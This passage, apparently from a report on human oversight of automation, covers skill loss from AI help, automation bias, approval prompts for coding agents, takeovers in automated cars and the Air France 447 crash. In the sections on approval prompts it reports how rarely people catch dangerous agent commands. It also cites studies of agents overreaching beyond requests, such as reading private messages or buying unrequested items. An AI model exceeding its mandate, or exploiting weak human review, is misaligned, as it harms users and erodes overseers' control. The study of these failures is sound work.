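| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
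| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the people who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Still, it is hard to blame AI help itself, because the top and bottom groups in the table both relied heavily on the assistant, but only the top group used it to understand the code.

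Larger experiments have found a similar pattern in simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people solved fraction problems with or without AI, which was then removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% in the comparison group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could help weaker participants avoid exclusion. When a second experiment screened people with a test before AI was available, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group.

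People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the participants had more likely missed some practice or become less willing to make an effort, especially since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments of this kind and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found a benefit while people had AI help and no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

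People's results with AI are a poor guide to what they can do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results were too high. People may also misjudge themselves. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had played a game with AI help did not reliably do better than the comparison group when they played without it, but they rated their success higher. A manager who wants to know whether clerks could take over has to test them with the system switched off.

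### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as answering approval prompts without much thought. She also no longer does the underlying work, so her knowledge fades and she depends on the shortcuts even more. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may also learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve.

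The best evidence is for the shortcuts people take when monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study doesn't show that the developers had once been better at checking code.

Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence for the decline from activities other than supervising agents. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study, a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. They describe no study that tested people before and after months of supervising agents. The doctors in the colonoscopy study used an aid while doing the examination themselves, which differs from supervising an agent that does the work. The effect on training is also an inference,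 and they present it as a possibility.

It is reasonable to infer that a user who mostly clicks "approve" will lose the ability to take over, since she gets hardly any practice. The inference is weaker for a user who questions the agent and works through its answers, as the two best scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. Oversight includes both kinds of use, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that oversight in general erodes this ability.

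Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not why a person's skill would decline. They also reply that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, which is a better reason to doubt that adaptation will be enough.

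### Practice, simulators and rotation

The simplest remedy is to keep doing some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. A claims office could have its clerks settle 5% of its 2,000 monthly claims by hand. At 15 minutes per claim, this would take 25 hours a month, or two and a half hours for each of ten clerks. That seems worth the time if it means the clerks can still settle claims when the system goes down on a storm weekend.

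The Polish study raises doubts about this remedy, though. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, and the doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, which is close to what those doctors were already doing. Practice probably helps more if people get feedback on what they missed, but neither colonoscopy study tested that.

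People may also avoid practicing without the system. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They were anonymous online workers, but a clerk with a daily target has a similar temptation. An office that wants its staff to practice unaided should lower the target for those hours and switch the system off.

Simulators let people practise for events that rarely happen. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to include general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions, then relied on them to think for themselves when the instructions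 didn't cover a situation. A claims office can use its archive as an inexpensive simulator. Clerks can settle old claims, including difficult ones, and immediately compare their decisions with what happened, although the archive won't show them new kinds of fraud.

Rotating the people who monitor can also protect their attention, but it makes it harder for them to know what is going on. Short turns make sense if people can watch a quiet display for only half an hour. But if each new watcher needs 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, she spends much of a short turn unable to help in an emergency. Turns would then have to overlap, and the office would have to pay two people for part of the time.

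Another approach is to change the task so that the person has to think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. For a claim, this takes about as long as settling it by hand, so an office could do it only for a sample. For people who are still learning, the AI can limit the help it gives. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted AI help during mathematics practice lowered high-school students' later performance without AI, but a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

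Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. An office could avoid most of that problem by telling clerks that some errors are tests and removing the test errors before any money is paid. Planted errors would show whether a clerk is paying attention, but she could catch every one and still be unable to run the claims desk by herself.

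### Skills worth keeping

Some lost skills no longer matter. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember exact command syntax as AI writes more code, but they still want people who can understand the code and find its errors. Likewise, a claims clerk probably doesn't need to be able to add up an invoice without a computer, but still needs to be able to recognise a forged one.

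How much skill an organisation must keep depends partly on whether it can stop the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically. The system then reaches a safe state, which limits harm without human help, so nobody has to take over in a hurry. For example, a claims system can hold all payments until Monday, although somebody must still know how to settle them. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and for failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system.

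Deciding in advance which skills are obsolete is hard because it requires predicting how the system will fail. The claim that a skill is obsolete is also convenient for a manager who wants to cut training. A reasonable precaution is to stop training people in a skill only after the office has handled a realistic failure without it.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to treating people as unreliable components that training and procedures must bring up to standard. They argue that variation in how people work is an asset because designers cannot foresee every condition a system will operate in. In one example, anaesthetic teams found that a new monitoring system did not show rapid changes in blood pressure in a usable way. They worked out an elaborate routine for setting up the screen before each heart operation, and came to call the result the "normal"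 screen.

Variation can also do harm, as when the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* departed from procedure by reporting a buoy he had not seen. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation needs limits, but they don't give a method for setting them. If their argument is right, drilling clerks in one standard response would probably prepare them poorly for taking over. Practice should include claims that don't fit the procedure, and the person in charge should ask the clerks how they settled them, since some of their improvised solutions may be better than the official one.

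## How much should people trust an automated system?

A clerk who can still settle claims by hand also needs to know which of the system's decisions to doubt. People should trust an automated system as much as its record on similar cases justifies, but they rarely see that record and may judge the system by how confident its answers sound. Even when they know how reliable it is, they still have to decide how much of its work to check. An office may know that its system gets 98% of claims right and still want a person to review the most expensive ones.

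### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust may lead people to rely on a system, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether they do. A clerk with forty claims waiting may accept an answer she doubts, while a colleague who trusts the system may settle a small claim by hand because that is quicker. A record of which answers people accepted is therefore weak evidence of how much they trusted the system.

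Lee and See take the terms misuse and disuse from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on a system where it is unsuitable, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did when they steered by a GPS receiver that had lost its signal. Disuse is rejecting a system where it is suitable, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

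How well trust fits a system depends on three properties:

- Calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and what it can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if a large change in what the system can do barely changes how far people trust it.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A clerk might trust the system to read dates but not to spot forgeries, and trust it less in the week after the supplier replaces the model.

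A person's trust in a system can be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution. Suppose a claims system is right on 99% of spoiled-food claims and 80% of illness claims, and the office receives equal numbers of each. A clerk who believes the system is right about 90% of the time on both types is close to its overall accuracy of 89.5%, but she will check too many food claims and too few illness claims.

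Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the system does, including its record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The office might know that the system settled last year's claims accurately, that it compares each invoice with the policy, and that the supplier designed it for households rather than businesses. Trust based on only one of these can collapse easily. Users can seldom inspect an AI agent's process, and its performance record may belong to a model that the supplier has since replaced.

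Hiring people who are suspicious of automation would not necessarily help catch its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they say this needs more research.

People can trust a system and still want to make the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults in which those who trusted an AI agent more also wanted to automate more of the task. But in their written answers, many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or final authority. These preferences concern imagined tasks and don't show how well people would use that authority.

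### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias, which means accepting a system's output despite evidence against it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a clerk might pay a claim with an impossible date because the system approved it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The clerk might miss a forged invoice, for instance, because no warning appeared.

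*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

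Other studies suggest that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the others 75.5%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, the odds of showing the bias were less than a tenth as high for more advanced trainees as for less advanced ones, but only 20 trainees took part.

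Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, but it becomes harmful when people stop using their own evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. The same article reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, so their review may be weakest in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

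### When review pays

Whether a person should review a result depends on the stakes as well as on trust. Review pays when:

chance of error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss from the error > cost of the review

Suppose the claims office lets its system handle larger claims. The system gets 2% of them wrong, each error costs €1,000, and a review takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, worth €4. If the clerk catches half the errors, a review saves 2% × 50% × €1,000 = €10 on average, which is more than it costs. If the clerk catches fewer than 20% of the errors, the office would lose less money by paying the claims unchecked.

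The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do by rejecting correct results. If the clerk also refuses 3% of the valid claims, and each wrong refusal costs €200 in complaints and rework, these refusals cost an average of 98% × 3% × €200 = €5.88 per review. That leaves €4.12 of the €10, barely more than the review itself costs. The rule also assumes that the reviewer can still prevent the loss.

Which claims a clerk reviews can matter more than how well she reviews them. Suppose the system marks the 10% of claims with its lowest confidence ratings, and these contain half of all its errors. One marked claim in ten is then wrong. Even a clerk who catches only a tenth of those errors saves €10 per review, compared with about €1.10 on unmarked claims. The office gains this only if the confidence ratings are accurate, which it can test by comparing error rates in marked and unmarked claims.

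When a task has several steps, the user also has to decide when to check the work. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten without an error in only about 60% of attempts. A user who discovers an error only at the end has to find the faulty step, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected total time spent on checking and repairs. In an experiment with 48 people, this approach took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The model minimises time rather than harm, so a step that nobody can undo may need a check even where the model wouldn't place one.

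### What approval prompts catch

The catch rate is the hardest part of the rule to know, and most organisations never measure it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts in which its coding agent asked permission to act. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. The figure alone can't show that, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, which suggests that they do object when they have a view. But they may also reject a plan because they don't want it, even if it isn't dangerous.

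Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate of stopping the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the older research on fading attention.

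In the claims office, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would save 2% × 13.6% × €1,000 = €2.72 per claim, less than the €4 that the review costs. If she caught 5%, she would save €1. With a 13.6% catch rate, review saves more than it costs once an error costs more than about €1,470. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

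Anthropic sells the product, and the results support a change it wanted to make. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the check stopped in the experiment, a figure needed to apply the rule. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

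In the published counts, the check missed 116 commands and the testers stopped only six of those, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. People who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but an office can't assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

Catch rates can be much higher in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions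 were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers had a single bad command to catch and didn't know it. Whether people block overreach also depends partly on whether they mind it. In this group, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

### Do experienced users judge better?

In a February 2026 study of its agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when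 necessary.

This could reflect better calibration. An experienced user may have learned which tasks the agent tends to get wrong, and may save her attention for those. There is some support for this, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. But another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

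Habit and convenience could produce the same figures. Manual approval is the default, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting that turns it off. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the data and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. An increase from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms, but it still leaves 91% of turns without an interruption.

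To tell better judgement from habit, a researcher would need to know whether the agent was going wrong when users interrupted it, and how often they let errors pass. If calibration improves, experienced users should interrupt more faulty turns without interrupting many more sound ones. Anthropic's study counts interruptions but not missed errors. Anthropic's later figures on approval prompts give some reason to doubt that users' judgement improved. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Someone who trusted the agent only with particular jobs would presumably write narrower rules.

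Two studies of software developers also leave the question open. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy are also more careful with the actions they do review.

### What improves calibration

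Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy, and the results are mostly disappointing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that record held for these questions, they would have done better by copying the AI's answers, so their problem was disuse, and the explanations didn't fix it.

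Longer explanations can lead people to trust an AI too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised participants' confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Showing people more of a system's working can make them trust it more without helping them tell when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people, chosen at random, also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right. When they conflicted, seeing them made no difference. The researchers had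 chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often a sign of accuracy, so the participants may have been applying a reasonable rule where it didn't work.

Explanations did make decisions more accurate in the car experiment, but mainly by persuading people to follow advice that was right three times out of four. The same explanations would do harm if the advice were usually wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance helped but that adding explanations brought no further benefit. Another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

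More specific explanations seem to help somewhat more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people were 12% more likely to switch answers appropriately when an explanation pointed to particular evidence in the question. It also cites earlier work in which explanations helped by showing where the AI might fail. For a claims clerk, a note that the invoice total is unreadable would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the claim seems valid.

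A system's stated confidence can also help, provided it is accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which AI advice with confidence scores led to better diagnoses than advice without them. People's confidence in themselves also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from the AI, which helps only if their confidence is justified. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), exercises that make people's self-confidence more accurate can improve reliance but aren't enough on their own. It also warns that some remedies for overreliance make people rely too little on AI.

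General warnings seem to do very little. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a small study of a system that tracked its users' trust, a fixed warning had almost no visible effect. Participants left their trust unchanged on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system's performance got worse. The study didn't assign its warnings and other prompts at random, so it can't establish cause and effect. Giving users more detail isn't a safe alternative either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a study in which seeing every step of an AI's work made users more critical but overloaded them, and the team's results didn't improve.

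Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they can accept a system's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if exercise brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Users found the what-if exercise more helpful, however, so a company that relied on user satisfaction to choose between the two would have chosen the less effective one.

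In Yan's experiment, people who set rules for an agent in advance blocked about 40% of its overreach, roughly 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action. Their rules determined whether the agent could always spend money, send messages, delete things or read private information, had to ask first, or could never do so. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Rules of "never" blocked every action they covered. Perhaps having written the rules made people feel protected, but the study isn't enough to confirm this. Yan also assigned the last participants only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

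The clearest improvement comes from telling people the right answers. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the advisor argued for right or wrong answers in the first four conversations, then measured whether it changed the person's mind in the fifth. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no less likely to be persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong.

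People could still be persuaded after feedback. In the first of the four experiments, an AI that had just been wrong four times won over 61% of participants on a final question they had been unsure about. The researchers used a model from early 2025 and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary work assistant has no such instruction, but its users also don't learn the correct answer a minute later. They may find out weeks afterwards, or never, that a command they approved was harmful, and they may never learn that one they rejected was safe.

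A claims office would therefore have to create the feedback itself. After clerks settle claims by hand for practice, the office could show them the system's decisions on the same claims. But if ten clerks settle a total of 100 claims a month and the system gets 2% wrong, there would be only about two errors among them, so most clerks would see none and might conclude that the system never fails. The office could give them more errors to learn from by adding old claims that the system got wrong, as long as it also tells them the real error rate.

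## How should control be handed over and taken back?

A clerk who rightly doubts a payment can stop it only if she gets control of the claim in time and has enough information to finish the work. A handover is a transfer of control between a person and a system, in either direction, and a takeover is a handover in which the person takes control back. Most of the research concerns takeovers, particularly in cars, where a late takeover can kill someone. But a careless handover to the system can make a takeover necessary later, as when the crew of a Boeing 737 left an old cruising altitude in the flight computer.

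### Giving a system the task

Whoever hands a task to a system has to supply the goal, the limits, the current state of the work, and the conditions for stopping or asking. Suppose a clerk passes a half-finished claim for a broken freezer to the office's AI agent. The goal is to pay what the policy covers, not to close the claim quickly. The limits are a maximum payment of €500 and no changes to the customer's bank details.

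The current state of a task is the easiest part of a handover to leave out, because the person handing over already knows it. If a clerk tells a customer on Tuesday that he can send a missing invoice by Friday but doesn't record this, the agent that takes over may refuse his claim on Wednesday because the invoice is missing. The office also has to decide when the agent should return the claim to the clerk, for example if the invoice is unreadable or the customer disputes the amount.

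*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for using automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h. The driver must switch the system on deliberately. It may start only if the driver is seated, belted and available to take over, it has passed its self-check, its data recorder is working, and the road and weather are suitable. The road must have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

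If one of these conditions lapses during the journey, the car must normally ask the driver to take over at once, so the same conditions determine when the system can start and when it must hand back control. A claims office could do the same by letting the agent settle only claims under policy wordings that staff have tested. Claims under a new wording would then go back to the clerks without anyone having to remember to redirect them.

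### How long a takeover takes

The time a person needs to take over is a sum:

time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

A person asked to take over has to notice the request, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out before harm becomes unavoidable. If these steps take longer than the time available, the system must reach a safe state by itself. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which is too little time even to notice it.

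A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 300 metres during a ten-second warning. A driver who needs one second to notice the warning, five to understand the situation, two to decide and one to act is in control after nine seconds and 270 metres. If she was deep in an email and needs eight seconds to understand the situation, she is in control after twelve seconds and 360 metres, two seconds after the warning period ends.

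If the car's sensors detected an obstacle only 200 metres ahead, the car would reach it in 6.7 seconds, too soon for either driver to take over. Braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes 30² ÷ (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres. The car therefore has 87.5 metres, or just under three seconds, before it must start braking, whatever the driver is doing.

These stage times are invented, and real ones vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway, because earlier research had concentrated on emergencies. They put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and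 about 800 in the longest. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their response times varied more.

*‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) recommends that designers plan for the whole range of takeover times rather than the average. That is sensible, although the longest times probably overstate what drivers need in an emergency, because the drivers studied were not facing one and some may have been in no hurry.

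A much larger body of evidence supports that reading. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster on average when the situation was more urgent. They were also faster if they were not holding a device, were not looking at something else, and received the request as a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts distractions by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind, and a phone game can occupy all four.

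Zhang found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the experiment. An owner who has to take over twice a year is probably closer to a first-timer, so repeated laboratory trials may make takeovers look quicker than they will be on the road. Zhang also found that the average and the spread of takeover times rose together. If they rise in proportion, a distraction that raises the average from three seconds to six also raises a slow driver's time from five seconds to ten. In their slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that they used each study's mean, so some individuals could have been much slower, and that collisions come from these outliers.

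The meta-analysis measured how long people took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. A driver can have her hands on the wheel within two seconds, completing the takeover as most studies measure it, without regaining situation awareness. She may still not know about the motorcycle in the next lane. In simulator experiments by Gold and colleagues, drivers who got less warning reacted faster but drove worse, and people who had been using the automation performed worse than people who had driven by hand throughout. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign if it means the driver didn't take the time to understand the situation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did by coming in early.

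### What the vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 calls the car's request for the driver to take back control a transition demand. The table applies the regulation's timings to a car that keeps travelling at 30 metres per second until it has to stop.

| Time since the demand began | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | Asks the driver to take over and suspends films or email on its built-in screens |
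| 4 seconds at the latest | 120 m | Makes the warning more intense |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 300 m | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver hasn't responded |
| 17.5 seconds | 412.5 m | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

After asking the driver to take over, the car has to keep driving for the first ten seconds, though it may slow down. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there, which means at least 412.5 metres away at 108 km/h and about 524 metres away at 130 km/h. After a severe failure, the car may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

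The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took 25.7 seconds to take back control, by which time this car would have been stationary for about eight seconds. Whether that is safe depends on where it stopped. The regulation requires the car to stop in the least risky place it can reach, but if it can't change lanes, that may be its own lane of a motorway.

The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver's readiness before she is needed. The car must have detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it demands a takeover. If she takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the system switches off only if the car also confirms that she is attentive, though she can still override it by steering. When the system switches off, it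 must not fall back to a mode that still steers or controls the speed. This guards against a mode error, in which the driver believes that the car is still doing part of the driving.

Looking attentive is weak evidence that a driver understands the situation, because she can watch the road without having worked out why she needs to take over.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also defines a "transition demand", as a demand that the "user-in-charge" assume control by the end of a set period, which begins when the vehicle communicates the demand. The definition does not specify the length of that period. It applies where the requirements for authorising a vehicle call for such demands, so the detail depends on those requirements.

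In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts that cover automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security products, explains that a system that depends on a "fallback user" will have to verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

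The drafts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will probably have to justify their own takeover times instead of citing a figure in the rules. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who must supervise these systems.

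### Air France 447

An airliner can't stop in flight while its crew prepares to take over, and on 1 June 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot without warning. French investigators reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the Atlantic 23 months after the crash.

At about two in the morning, the captain of the Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris went to rest. Before he left, the co-pilot who was flying briefed the colleague taking the captain's seat on the turbulence, the cloud and why they couldn't climb. The investigators judged that the briefing conveyed the necessary information. But the captain did not say explicitly which of the two was now in command, and he left no instructions for crossing the belt of storms ahead.

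At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings disagreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up.

The co-pilot noticed at once and announced within seconds that he had the controls. He also pulled the nose up abruptly and much too far. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the disconnection, it was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

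The two co-pilots remarked that they had lost the airspeed readings but did not call for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but not at high altitude or with so many messages appearing. No message indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed, although a series of others appeared, including one that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began. The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

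The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data on the wing's angle and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning returned.

The original fault made the speed displays wrong for about a minute at most. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, which conveyed their state of mind but not the sequence of events. He would have had to question them to make a diagnosis, and there was no time. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

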